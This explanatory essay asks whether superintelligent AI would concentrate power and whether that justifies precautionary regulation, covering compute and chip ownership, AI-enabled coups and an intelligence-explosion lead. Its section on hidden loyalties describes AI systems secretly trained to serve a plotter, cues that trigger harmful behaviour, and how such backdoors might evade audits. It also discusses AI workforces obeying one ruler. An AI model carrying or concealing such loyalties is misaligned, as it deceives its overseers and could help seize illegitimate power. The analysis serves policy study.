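# Does superintelligent AI concentrate power, and what does that mean for precautionary regulation?

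## What is the argument about power, superintelligence and precaution?

A superintelligence is an AI system, so far hypothetical, that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all cognitive work, from physics to military planning to sales. One long-standing worry is that people would lose control of such a system. A separate worry is that even if the system obeyed, the company, government or individual giving the orders might gain more power than anyone has ever held, and might be able to keep it.

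Some people conclude that governments should impose strict, early limits on building superintelligence, without waiting for proof of harm. Critics can fully accept the danger and still reject such rules. They argue that AI work is easier to hide than nuclear weapons work, that rules don't change what dangerous people want, and that strong regulators are also a concentration of power.

### The argument in four lines

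1. Developers may build superintelligence.
2. Superintelligence would give its controller far more power than others have.
3. The result could be hard to reverse.
4. So strict rules should come before proof of harm.

Line 4 is the conclusion, and the other lines are its premises. Lines 1 and 3 claim only that something is possible, which makes them easier to defend than forecasts. To use invented numbers, suppose someone thinks there is a 50% chance that superintelligence arrives, a 50% chance that it shifts power to a few people if it does, and a 50% chance that the shift is permanent if it happens. Together, these estimates imply a one-in-eight chance of permanent rule by a few people. That outcome is unlikely, but one in eight is a high probability for something so serious.

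The argument depends mostly on the claim that a concentration of power might be irreversible. Ordinary regulation can wait until a harm happens, because legislators can learn from it and then pass a law. Societies correct abuses of power through courts, elections, competitors and rival states. If the harm is that somebody escapes these checks, there may be nobody left who could pass the law afterwards. If a company only gained a large lead for eighteen months before its rivals caught up, competition law might be enough.

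The argument also needs to assume that concentrated power would be bad and that rules would make it less likely with tolerable drawbacks, neither of which the four lines state. In *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020) offer a reason to think it would be bad that does not depend on anyone's politics. They suggest that most people would rather be certain of power over one life, their own, than take a 10% chance of power over ten lives and a 90% chance of none. Both options give the same expected amount of power (0.1 × 10 = 1 life), so the preference implies that each further unit of power is worth less to its holder than the last. People who do not know who will build superintelligence first therefore have reason to want power spread widely. This reason is weaker for a developer who is confident of building it first.

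### Power and its concentration

Power here means the ability to achieve many different aims, even against resistance. In the philosophical study *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales borrows a similar notion from Joseph Carlsmith, who defines power as whatever tends to be useful to many different agents, regardless of their goals. Money fits this definition, and so does control of a general-purpose technology such as computing.

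Philosophers also distinguish power-to, a person's capacity to do a broad range of things, from power-over, the ability to make other people do what they otherwise would not. Power over others need not wrong them. Bales repeats the example of an honourable basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. He reserves "domination" for illegitimate power over others. One sign that such power is illegitimate is that the holder could use it against those people's interests. On some accounts, that ability is enough to make the power illegitimate, even if the holder never uses it.

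That is close to power concentration, which is a shift of power to so few people or bodies that others can no longer check them. Having a lot of power does not by itself meet this definition. For example, an elected government with a vast army can still lose an election or a court case.

Three kinds of power matter for the argument. Economic power is control over income, assets and production. Political power is the ability to make decisions that bind other people, and military power is the ability to use or threaten force. Those who hold one kind can use it to gain the others. *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), an essay against building superintelligence, describes a handful of giant companies that absorb much of social and economic life and then either take over governments or come under government control.

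It also matters who ends up with the power. In the extreme case described by Bostrom and colleagues, one nation, organisation or individual owns and controls everything. Each of these possibilities calls for a different remedy. A state can tax or break up a dominant company as long as the state remains stronger. Other states are the outside check on a dominant state. A single ruler has historically depended on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, but AI could weaken that dependence. A law that binds companies does little to stop a government that wants the same systems for itself.

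### What makes a rule precautionary

Precautionary regulation restricts an activity before anyone has proven harm, often by making the developer show that the activity is safe. In most countries, for example, a manufacturer must provide evidence that a drug is safe before selling it. Liability law, by contrast, applies after someone is injured and sues.

Aguirre proposes both precautionary measures and liability. As precautions, he wants developers of the most capable systems to give extensive guarantees of safety and controllability before development and deployment, and he wants hard caps on the computation that goes into AI. He also wants strict liability, which makes a developer pay for damage whether or not it was careless. Liability can deter harm in advance, but courts can collect damages only afterwards, and only from a defendant they can still compel to pay. If the harm is that no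 court can compel the defendant any longer, liability cannot remedy it.

### Superintelligence and the AI of late 2026

Superintelligence would be well beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), which OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. In September 2026, OpenAI said that its model GPT-6 Astra likely marks the onset of AGI (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Aguirre imagines superintelligent systems that run hundreds of times faster than people and combine into groups larger and more effective than any human organisation, so they could stand in for whole companies or nations.

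As of December 2026, the best AI systems are strong but uneven. The latest assessment from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, is *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that leading models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length doubles roughly every 3.6 months. The models' judgment lags behind, and when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using data from inside OpenAI and Google, that AI handles much shorter tasks in real work than charts of task length suggest. AI is also speeding up its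 own development. METR estimated that the AI developer Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

### Chips, compute and weights

Most proposals for controlling superintelligence would control the machinery behind it. GPT-6.2 Astra can serve as the example. OpenAI released it on 17 November 2026, and *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* describes it as the company's new frontier model. "Frontier" AI means the most capable general-purpose systems at a given time.

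A model of this sort is a neural network, a mathematical structure whose behaviour depends on billions or trillions of numbers called weights. During training, computers repeatedly adjust the weights in the direction that improves a score on some task, until the network performs well. Nobody writes the weights by hand. The finished model is essentially a very large file of numbers plus the software that runs it.

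Training an AI model takes an enormous amount of arithmetic. This work, or the hardware that does it, is called compute, and the work is measured in FLOP, where one FLOP is one arithmetic operation. Suppose a developer trains a model on 50,000 specialised chips for 100 days, and each chip performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the peak speed of Nvidia's widely used H100. A hundred days is 8.64 million seconds, so the total is 50,000 × 10^15 × 8.64 million, or about 4 × 10^26 FLOP. Real runs reach only part of the peak speed, so their total would be lower. If a rule applies only above a set amount of training compute, that amount is called a compute threshold. With a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, the rule would probably cover this imaginary run, but it would not cover one a hundred times smaller.

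Inference is running the finished model. When a customer asks GPT-6.2 Astra a question, chips in a data centre pass the question through the model's weights to produce an answer. OpenAI charges outside developers $8 per million input tokens (fragments of text) and $40 per million output tokens, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). OpenAI's *The demand for frontier intelligence* reports that weekly requests to its frontier models per active business user grew 3.5-fold between 20 April and 22 November 2026. A training run ends, but the compute needed for inference grows with every user and every extra copy of the model running.

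Customers of GPT-6.2 Astra send requests and receive answers but never hold the weights. The same was true of all eight releases that TecAdmin lists for 9 to 18 November, from Anthropic, Google, Alibaba and OpenAI. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, and anyone with suitable hardware can run them, alter them or pass them on. A thief who copied closed weights could do much the same without repeating the training.

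Control over a powerful model depends on both its weights and the chips that run it. The weights are data, and a copy can cross a border in an afternoon or less, but someone has to manufacture, ship, power and cool the chips. Aguirre stresses that only a handful of companies make this specialised hardware, and he bases the case for enforceable limits on that fact.

### Where the argument came from

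Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn wrote the first version of their paper in 2016 at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute. They assumed that superintelligence would arrive this century and said they would not defend that assumption. They asked in which direction policy should move if this were true, whatever a person's initial political views.

They distinguished two ways power might shift. One was "concentration", in which wealth or influence becomes more unequal, and the other was "permutation", a reshuffle that makes present rank a weaker predictor of future rank. The argument for precaution depends on concentration, but people often confuse the two. A country that fears a rival will overtake it fears permutation, which could leave the world no more unequal than before.

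Bostrom and colleagues held that extreme concentration of power was more likely during a transition to superintelligence than in ordinary times, though they did not call it likely. They pointed to possible causes such as a decisive lead for the first developer and automated security forces that free a regime from needing public support. They therefore proposed a goal they named continuity, which includes keeping concentration from growing unnecessarily large. But they also wanted speedy progress, so that people now alive can enjoy the benefits, and warned of ill-conceived regulation that governments rush through. Their paper supports the argument's concern about concentrated power more than its conclusion about precautionary regulation.

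On 22 May 2023, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, three of OpenAI's founders, proposed rules for advanced AI in the company's *Governance of superintelligence*. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of the largest corporations. They said the world would eventually need something like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities. Any project above a threshold of capability or compute would have to accept inspections, audits, safety tests and limits on deployment, and tracking compute and energy use would help make this workable. Projects below the threshold would not need licences or audits. Leading developers might also agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability.

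The three founders made only one precautionary remark, that given the possibility of existential risk (a threat to humanity's survival or its whole future), "we can't just be reactive". They therefore based their case for early rules on that risk rather than on the concentration of power. They did ask for strong public oversight of the most powerful systems, but admitted that they did not yet know how to design it. Aguirre later combined these arguments, listing power concentration among the dangers and limits on compute among the remedies. Bills and treaty proposals have since included several of these ideas.

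### Three standard objections

OpenAI's comparison with the IAEA raises the question of whether inspectors could detect a secret AI project. Nuclear inspectors look for rare materials and the specialised plants that produce them. AI development uses chips, electricity and code, and a data centre that trains a forbidden model may resemble one that runs models for customers. If inspectors cannot find secret projects, strict rules mainly slow down the projects they can find. Supporters of regulation hope that secret projects can be detected because frontier training needs so many chips and only a few firms make them.

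Others object that rules do not change motives. A bad actor, meaning a person, group or state that would knowingly use AI to seize power or cause mass harm, will still want to do so after a law passes. If only the scrupulous comply, the law could even help such an actor take the lead. How widely this objection applies depends on who is building AI. Bostrom and colleagues feared a race in which developers neglect safety because each wants to be first, and Aguirre describes nations that feel compelled to join for fear of a rival's advantage. Such developers and nations build mainly because others are building. A rule that visibly held their rivals back might change what they do, even if their motives stayed the same.

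Critics who raise the third objection share the worry that superintelligence could concentrate power, but argue that precautionary regulation could do so too. An authority that can inspect every large data centre, license models and close down offenders holds a great deal of power. A government that restrains private developers may keep the strongest systems for itself, and established firms can bear the cost of compliance more easily than new ones. Early writers on the subject saw some of this. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledged that averting a catastrophe might require intensive global surveillance or a single decision-making authority for the whole world. OpenAI's founders thought that stopping superintelligence would require something like a global surveillance regime, and that even this might fail. They gave this as a reason to go on building.

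If regulators could not detect violations, or could not deter them, the rules would be useless or would bind only the law-abiding. A regulator with too much power would also be a failure, because the argument for precaution is about avoiding concentrated power. Supporters of precaution therefore have to compare the concentration of power that superintelligence might bring with the concentration that enforcement would create. That comparison depends partly on how easy it is to hide AI work, since inspections have to be more intrusive to be effective when hiding is easier.

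## Why would superintelligence give power to whoever controls it?

The main reason to think that superintelligence would make its controller so powerful is that it could do the work for which even dictators now need other people. Vladimir Putin can't collect Russia's taxes or carry its army's rifles himself, as the interviewer Rob Wiblin remarks in a conversation with the researcher Tom Davidson for the nonprofit 80,000 Hours. Officials and soldiers do these jobs, and they can stall, leak, strike or refuse. A ruler therefore has to keep enough of them content, or at least keep them believing that everyone else will obey.

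Coups depend on this kind of cooperation. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power* to explain how they usually work. Soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and be on the winning side, so each does what he expects the others to do. Plotters change that expectation by seizing a radio station, announcing that the generals support them, and occupying a few important buildings. They then rely on nobody objecting publicly. A tenth of an army can succeed this way even if most of the rest prefers the old government, because soldiers who oppose the coup can't safely find out how many others do too.

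Keeping power is harder than seizing it. In Ghana, soldiers who had staged a coup eventually handed government back to a more democratic regime because discontent was so widespread. Davidson suggests that a junta with sufficiently powerful AI could use it to replace people who refuse to cooperate.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of possible catastrophes, argues that concentration of power alone does not establish that catastrophe or permanent disempowerment will follow. Anyone who predicts either outcome also has to explain how influence becomes harmful and why the available ways of correcting it fail.

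Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar try to explain both in *AI-Enabled Coups* (April 2025), a report from Forethought, a research organisation in Oxford. They consider AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons design, strategic planning, persuasion and hacking, and that can also run robots able to replace soldiers and manual workers. Nothing close to this existed at the time. Their three risk factors are AI workforces loyal to one leader, hidden loyalties, and exclusive access to the strongest capabilities. Their argument does not depend on AI actually obeying its controllers, since a leader who wrongly believed it would obey might still stage a coup before losing control.

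### Workforces loyal to one leader

A leader has to win and keep the loyalty of human staff, but whom an AI workforce obeys depends on how its makers train and instruct it. A president who could replace soldiers with robots that put his orders first would not have to persuade human soldiers to obey. He could even replace the allies who helped him take power, and leave AI systems to pursue his goals far into the future.

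The same applies to civilian officials. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, warns that automated administration removes human discretion from government. That discretion allows an official on an electoral commission to reject an improper order. Governments also often hold legal powers that they lack the staff to use fully. With cheap AI labour, a leader could do so, for example by enforcing minor laws only against opponents.

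Governments may automate these jobs without any plan for a coup. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) predicts that military leaders will want to replace human operators with AI because it is faster and potentially cheaper, and that holding back may look irresponsible. The paper states that human control of nuclear weapons was necessary to avoid a worldwide nuclear war, and raises the question of whether military AI could leave room for the disobedience that human control allowed. It proposes that each country might insist that its *adversaries* keep humans in charge.

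A leader might be able to obtain obedient robots without breaking the law. Davidson believes the drafters of the US Constitution clearly meant to limit the president's control of the military. But the Constitution does not mention robot armies, and he is not confident that a line-by-line reading would forbid one that simply obeys the commander-in-chief. Today's military AI follows instructions and leaves legal judgment to its human operators, so a president could present obedience as the existing practice.

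This mechanism works only if AI can fully replace people in the jobs where refusal matters, and if its designers rank the leader's orders above the law or leave the ranking unclear. Davidson thinks a loyal tenth of the army would be enough if the rest did nothing during a constitutional crisis.

Designers could instead build AI that refuses. Anthropic has published a constitution that describes how its model Claude should behave. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, a *California Law Review* article, quotes a passage that compares Claude to a soldier who won't fire on peaceful protesters. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse to "assist with actions that would help concentrate power in illegitimate ways", even when the request comes from Anthropic. Military robots that reliably behaved like this might restrain a ruler better than conscripts do, because a ruler can threaten conscripts' families.

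An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, disputes the comparison between a real constitution and the document Anthropic wrote mainly for Claude. Political constitutions limit rulers to protect the people they rule, which Anthropic did not set out to do. A developer that trains its model to refuse could later train it to obey. It is also difficult to say what a loyal but law-abiding machine should do if a president and a court disagree about which orders are legal. Obedient AI armies are therefore avoidable, but that depends on who decides how the machines behave and who can change that decision.

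### Hidden loyalties

An AI system with a hidden loyalty would appear to serve an institution while working for someone else, like a human spy. According to Forethought's report on coups, an executive at a leading AI developer is most likely to plant such a loyalty, although an official, an employee or a foreign state might also try.

The danger comes from using AI to build AI. If AI systems take over the research at a company, whoever directs them could make the next generation secretly loyal to that person or group, with few people watching. That generation would help build the one after it, and the loyalty could be passed on until it reached systems that governments and armies buy. Even if an army inspected those systems carefully before buying them, the inspection might come too late to catch it.

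Some of the techniques needed to give AI systems hidden loyalties already exist. Davidson cites an experiment in which Anthropic trained a model to behave properly in ordinary conditions and harmfully when given a particular cue. In his 80,000 Hours interview, he called such deception unsophisticated and thought that testers who tried enough inputs would probably discover it. He expects developers to be able to build in hidden loyalties before AI systems accidentally develop and conceal aims of their own, because a developer could put a large research effort into the concealment.

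It would be difficult for a plotter to keep the scheme hidden for years as detection methods improved. Long after training, auditors might invent a test that the company could not have anticipated, run it on a stored copy of the model, and expose the scheme. Records of the training data could also survive as evidence. Davidson raised these difficulties in the AXRP interview. He added that armed forces would probably use hundreds of different AI systems in hundreds of kinds of equipment, and that making all of them secretly obey one plotter might be too hard.

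The interviewer, Daniel Filan, suggested another deterrent. A company that can make a model feign loyalty to the public should worry that the model is also feigning loyalty to the company. Davidson was not convinced, because the company could keep private tests that it had never taught the model to pass. But he agreed that a developer with serious doubts about its model's loyalty might hesitate to push for the military to use it.

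A head of state has less need for hidden loyalties in AI systems, because he can openly demand loyal systems and claim that he is entitled to them. Hidden loyalties therefore matter mainly for people outside the chain of command.

### Exclusive access to the strongest AI

If everyone had equally capable AI, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because others could use their own AI to resist. Exclusive access removes that check. Forethought's coups report estimates that a leading developer could run 1 to 10 billion AI workers by 2030, if AI by then needs no more computation than a human brain to do the same work. Because they could work day and night, about five times human working hours, they would supply as much labour as 5 to 50 billion people. In his 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson suggests that an executive who quietly diverted just 1% of a company's compute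 could have the equivalent of a million brilliant people looking for ways to seize power.

Access to the most capable models could narrow for respectable reasons. Developers already use new models internally for months before releasing them. They would probably never offer the public a system that can design weapons or break into military networks, and they might restrict their own employees too. To get access, a chief executive could insist on an exemption, and a president could cite national security. Hundreds of researchers now need the best models to do their jobs, but they will no longer need access if AI takes over those jobs.

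The mechanism requires a wide gap in AI capability that lasts long enough for somebody to exploit it, and it requires that better thinking produces power in the world. How far ahead the leading developers are has to be measured. The second requirement is especially open to doubt, because a brilliant plan still needs people or machines to carry it out, and opponents have courts, police and AI of their own, even if that AI is somewhat worse.

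Davidson concedes much of this. He finds it "a lot less clear" that exclusive access would be enough by itself, and expects a would-be ruler to use it mainly for advice on getting loyal systems into the government and army. He also doubts that current training improves strategic planning much. A computer can check a program or a proof immediately, but a political strategy plays out slowly in a complicated society, which gives AI much less to learn from. He expects AI to become good at planning later than at coding and mathematics.

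### How someone might take over a state

In the 80,000 Hours interview, Davidson divides the ways of seizing a country into military coups, the use of privately built force, and an elected leader's gradual removal of checks on their power. More than 200 coups succeeded between 1950 and 2010, but very few were in mature democracies, where soldiers are loyal to democratic institutions and expect their colleagues to be too.

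An AI-enabled military coup would use robots in place of those soldiers. The robots might openly obey a president, secretly obey someone at the company that made them, or be taken over by a hacker. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) explains that hacking is attractive because it can give the attacker control of an enemy's weapons, while a bomb only destroys them. If one developer's AI designed most of a country's military systems in a hurry, many of them might share the same flaws.

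This route requires armies to deploy autonomous weapons widely, though not to replace every soldier. A reasonable objection is that arms manufacturers have made tanks and fighter planes for generations, and Davidson knows of no case in which one used them to stage a coup. He explains that the weapons needed soldiers, who had their own commitment to the law, and that several competing suppliers would have had to conspire. Robots would remove the need for soldiers. Several suppliers would still have to conspire unless one or two AI developers came to dominate, which is why Forethought wants armies to buy from several.

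A company could build a private force without infiltrating an existing army. Raising a private army today takes many people and a long time, so the government would notice and shut it down. Forethought imagines a company that automates its research, then its factories, and grows into an enormous, legal industrial business. When the government tries to break it up as a monopoly, the chief executive orders his robots to make swarms of small drones and attack key officials.

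The scenario depends on cheap machine labour for physical work as well as research. Forethought cites a rough estimate that a humanoid robot costs $18 an hour to own and run, and that mass production could bring this below $1. But factories also need metal, electricity, land and permits, all of which outsiders can see. The government would start with far more force than the company and could step in early if it understood what was happening. This route relies more than the other two on very fast technological progress.

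An elected leader can weaken the checks on their power without robots. Hugo Chávez came to power in Venezuela after some forty years of healthy democracy, and over the following decades its checks and balances largely disappeared. In Hungary, Viktor Orbán pressured the media and changed the electoral system. AI could help such a leader plan campaigns, watch opponents, find loopholes in constitutional law and replace reluctant officials. It could also make governments less dependent on taxpayers. Governments that rely on oil revenue often become less accountable to their citizens, and the same might happen to a government that drew most of its revenue from AI companies.

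The leader would need better AI than his opponents, or enough authority to install loyal systems throughout the state. Opposition parties, courts and journalists could use AI too. The most extreme historical cases also did not begin in the most mature democracies. Norway has large oil revenues and remains a democracy, so such revenues need not end democracy in a country whose institutions are already strong. Still, this route requires the fewest major technological advances. It has recent precedents, and a president can take each step in public and claim it is legitimate.

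### When labour loses its value

People may lose power even if nobody plots to take it. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the Oxford economist Carvalho (2025) examines what happens to democracy when the wealthy no longer need workers. Following earlier research, he argues that European elites shared wealth and power in the nineteenth and twentieth centuries partly to prevent riots and strikes. Industry also needed healthy, educated workers, so the rich had a practical interest in public schools and hospitals.

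AI and robots could end powerful people's dependence on other people's work. Even feudal lords needed peasants to grow their food, and stewards, clerks and blacksmiths to run their estates. Carvalho imagines a family that owns a car factory and spends the proceeds from selling cars on food, clothing and household staff. The state taxes the profits, the wages and the purchases. If the family converted the factory to make robots that grew its food and did its housework, there would be no wages or sales left to tax, and a strike would no longer hurt the owners.

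Carvalho argues that elites who neither need workers nor fear revolt would have little reason to pay for a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone. Many people expect governments to respond to mass unemployment with such a scheme, but he objects that this assumes democratic institutions will survive the change. Surveillance could also reduce the threat of revolt. He cites research by Martin Beraja and colleagues, who found that local governments in China respond to unrest by buying facial-recognition technology and that these purchases quell the unrest.

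He also describes how AI companies themselves might gain power. Once other businesses have reorganised around AI, the leading suppliers could raise prices, absorb their customers' profits, or punish a company or country by cutting off its access. Losing access would be like a strike by much of the country's workforce, except that the owners would call it. But suppliers would only have this power if AI remained expensive to develop. DeepSeek-R1, an open model from China, weakened this argument in January 2025 by showing that a developer could match leading American systems at lower cost. If small organisations could run AGI on their own computers, suppliers couldn't threaten to cut them off. Carvalho replies that companies selling AI applications might dominate instead, and that governments could protect the leading companies by restricting everyone else on security grounds.

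Workers would lose their bargaining power only if AI and robots replaced nearly all human work, including physical work. If people remained essential to even a few important industries, they could still strike there. The number of AI companies does not matter, because even a thousand competing suppliers would make workers unnecessary if their machines did everything more cheaply.

Citizens also have bargaining power as voters, not only as workers. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians court them because they vote. Unless someone abolishes elections, people without jobs could vote to tax the owners of AI or to take a share of the ownership. Carvalho doubts that elections would remain effective for long once the rich no longer depended on everyone else. He is predicting how elites would behave over many years, which would give voters some time to act while they still could. He presents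 this scenario as a "tail risk", meaning an unlikely but very bad outcome, and says that AI might instead bring abundance and unprecedented freedom.

### How a lead grows

Most of these mechanisms are more dangerous if one developer's AI is far more capable than its competitors'. If AI systems take over AI research, they could improve their successors, which would do the next round of research even faster. Researchers call a very rapid version of this process an intelligence explosion. During one, a lead of only a few months might become a very large lead in capability.

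A simple formula shows why. Let "effective AI labour" be the total work a developer's AI can do, given the number of copies and their speed and skill. Suppose it doubles every *T* months, and a rival follows the same path *L* months behind. The rival always has what the leader had *L* months ago. Since then the leader's labour has doubled *L/T* times, so the leader has 2^(*L/T*) times as much as the rival.

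If AI labour doubles every twelve months, a leader four months ahead of its rival has 2^(4/12), or about 1.26, times as much. That 26% advantage is useful but hardly overwhelming. If labour doubles every four months, the leader has twice as much as its rival, and if it doubles every month, the leader has 2^4, or 16, times as much.

| Lead | Doubling every 12 months | Doubling every 4 months | Doubling every month |
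|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.06 | 1.19 | 2 |
| 4 months | 1.26 | 2 | 16 |
| 12 months | 2 | 8 | 4,096 |

Nobody knows what *T* would be during an intelligence explosion. Faisal reports that the length of tasks AI can finish doubles every 3.6 months, but we can't infer *T* from this because the figure measures task length, not the amount of work done.

The formula also assumes that both developers grow at the same rate. Davidson points out that the first to automate its research would get a boost that the others lack. Suppose two developers start level, but the one that has automated doubles its AI labour every month and the other doubles its own every four months. After four months, the first has 16 times its original amount and the second has twice, so the first has 8 times as much as the second. After eight months, it has 64 times as much. In this example, the leader keeps pulling further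 ahead until the rival automates too.

In practice, rivals could catch up more easily. A rival with enough chips could reduce *L* almost to zero overnight by stealing the leader's weights, which Carvalho considers fairly easy. Rivals can also imitate the leader by studying published research or the leader's products. Knowing that something is possible helps them avoid some of the leader's dead ends.

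Physical bottlenecks would slow the doubling. According to Carvalho, one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes 92% of the world's advanced processors, and a single Dutch company, ASML, makes the equipment that prints the most advanced chips. Sixteen times as much research labour will not build a chip factory sixteen times as fast, because physical steps such as letting concrete set still take time.

A larger lead also makes it harder for rivals to match the leader by forming an alliance. Two rivals that each have half as much AI labour as the leader can match it by working together, but if each rival had only a sixteenth as much, it would take sixteen of them.

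Whoever leads in AI could also work to stay ahead. Forethought's coups report mentions buying up chips, lobbying for restrictions on competitors and sabotaging their projects. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* adds that a leading company or country could file patents on an unprecedented scale, or use temporary influence to shape regulation in its favour. These tactics might preserve an advantage after the growth that created it had slowed.

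### The first project as a world government

A large enough lead could amount to control of the world. Forethought's short research note *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the first project to build AGI might become a world government without anyone planning it.

If developers can make AGI follow their intentions, they must decide who has the final say when its instructions are unclear or need changing. The obvious choice is the project's own governing board. If an intelligence explosion then quickly turned AGI into superintelligence, the board would control technology far more advanced than anything the rest of the world had.

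The project might then have a decisive strategic advantage, which the note defines as technological and other advantages sufficient for complete world domination. It might be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army very quickly, disarm other militaries without bloodshed and stop anyone else from developing superintelligence. It could choose to share its power, for instance by publishing the model's weights.

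The ability to stop competitors is particularly important because it could make the advantage permanent. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) describes a holder of superintelligence that forcibly ends every other AI programme. A country that falls behind can usually hope to catch up, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb four years after the United States, but it would lose that hope if the leader prevented it from trying.

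All this requires an intelligence explosion that is fast, lasts long enough to produce very great capabilities, and needs little help from outside the project. According to Forethought's note, an explosion is fairly likely, but nobody knows how fast, sustained or concentrated it would be. The note calls the list of possible feats speculative and says only that the evidence cannot rule out an extreme case. It also mentions a "not much" outcome, in which bottlenecks hold AI back, competitors soon catch up and governments cope.

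Other people could also intervene. According to the note, a private company is less likely to become a world government than a project run by one or more states, because the company's own government could monitor it and take it over by force, though any government intervention would probably be hasty.

If a government ran the project, other countries could threaten war, or refuse to supply essential parts for making chips, unless the leading country gave them access to the model's weights. A country with nuclear missiles on submarines could threaten war even if its own AI was years behind, and the leading country would have to be very sure it could disarm that country before refusing. These threats would be weaker against a broad coalition of states, which might include the whole chip supply chain and would have fewer enemies. But several governments would then share control of the project,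 and each could resist if another tried to dominate it.

The threats that might restrain the leader are also dangerous. According to the note, countries that fear a foreign world government could steal the weights, take shortcuts on safety to catch up, or launch military strikes. The note therefore recommends that the project offer outsiders major benefits and credible assurances that it will respect their sovereignty.

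## Is control over advanced AI concentrating now?

A project that hoped to dominate the world would need a large and lasting lead, and public measurements up to November 2026 do not show one. Several developers have taken turns in the lead, and models that anyone can download have stayed months behind the best commercial ones. But five companies already own most of the world's AI chips, and their share has grown.

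### Who owns and who uses the chips

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the AI industry, estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google, the largest owner, holds around a quarter of all AI compute sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world’s compute?*, and about three quarters of that comes from chips it designed itself.

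These figures are estimates, because chip owners do not publish complete inventories. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* starts from chipmakers' revenue, then uses company statements, analysts' estimates and press reports to work out who bought the chips. It converts different chips into H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100. Google's TPUv7 counts as about 2.3 units because its peak speed is about 2.3 times that of the H100, though real performance varies with the task.

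The estimates leave out chips smuggled into China, and hundreds of thousands to millions of chips have no known owner (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026, *How to Catch a GPU*). The exact shares are therefore uncertain, but the rise from 63% to 71% is probably more reliable than either number because Epoch used the same method throughout.

Epoch AI's data on chip ownership don't show how much compute OpenAI and Anthropic use, because both rent nearly all their chips and the data count rented chips under the cloud company that owns them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) therefore separately estimates how much compute five leading developers used, based on their power capacity, financial filings and data centres.

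| Developer | H100-equivalents in use, December 2025 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

Together these total about 6.1 million. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that about 16 million were in operation worldwide, so the five developers used less than two fifths of them. Much of the rest went to cloud customers and to systems that choose which posts and advertisements people see.

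The split between the owners and users of AI chips is a modest check on both. OpenAI rents from several cloud companies, so none of them can easily dictate to it by threatening to cut it off. If a developer tried to seize power with its own model, the owner of the chips it ran on could switch them off. Google is the main exception, since it designs chips, owns more of them than anyone else and has a leading AI laboratory. Others may follow. *The Changing Shape of the U.S. AI Capex Boom* (Klein, November 2026) describes the AI laboratories as becoming hyperscalers, the industry's word for companies with enormous data centres.

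### Spending and suppliers

The ownership figures stop at the end of 2025, but later spending suggests where ownership is heading. The same five hyperscalers spent $230 billion on capital expenditures in the third quarter of 2026, 118% more than a year earlier, according to Understanding AI's *19 charts that explain the state of AI* (2026). Analysts expect them to spend well over $1 trillion in 2027. This money also pays for buildings and other equipment, and some goes to projects unrelated to AI.

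Current spending matters because most AI chips are new. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grew steadily at that rate and nobody retired old chips, about 60% of it would be less than a year old at any time (1 − 1/2.5 = 0.6). Companies that outspend everyone else for a year or two can therefore end up with most of the world's capacity, but they could lose that position within a few years if they stopped buying.

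Whether they can continue depends partly on investors. Amazon, Google, Meta and Oracle now spend more on capital investment than their businesses generate in cash, so they have turned to borrowing and selling shares. OpenAI hoped to raise $30 billion in its most recent funding round but raised $11 billion. Unlike a dictator with a loyal army, a company that needs outside funding has to keep convincing investors that its plans will make money.

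The companies that supply the chips face even less competition. TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and, as Koopmanschap and Barten explain, dominates the packaging that joins them to memory. Only SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. These suppliers, like ASML, which makes chip-printing machines, can charge high prices and choose whom to serve first. This market power doesn't let them command anyone who isn't trying to buy from them.

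Governments can turn a supplier's position into political power. The United States already restricts exports of advanced chips, which affects what other countries can build. It also has legal authority over the data centres on its territory. According to Bogaart and colleagues, 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. This concentration may matter more politically than the division of chips among five American companies, because one government could regulate or requisition most of them.

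### Who gets the newest capabilities

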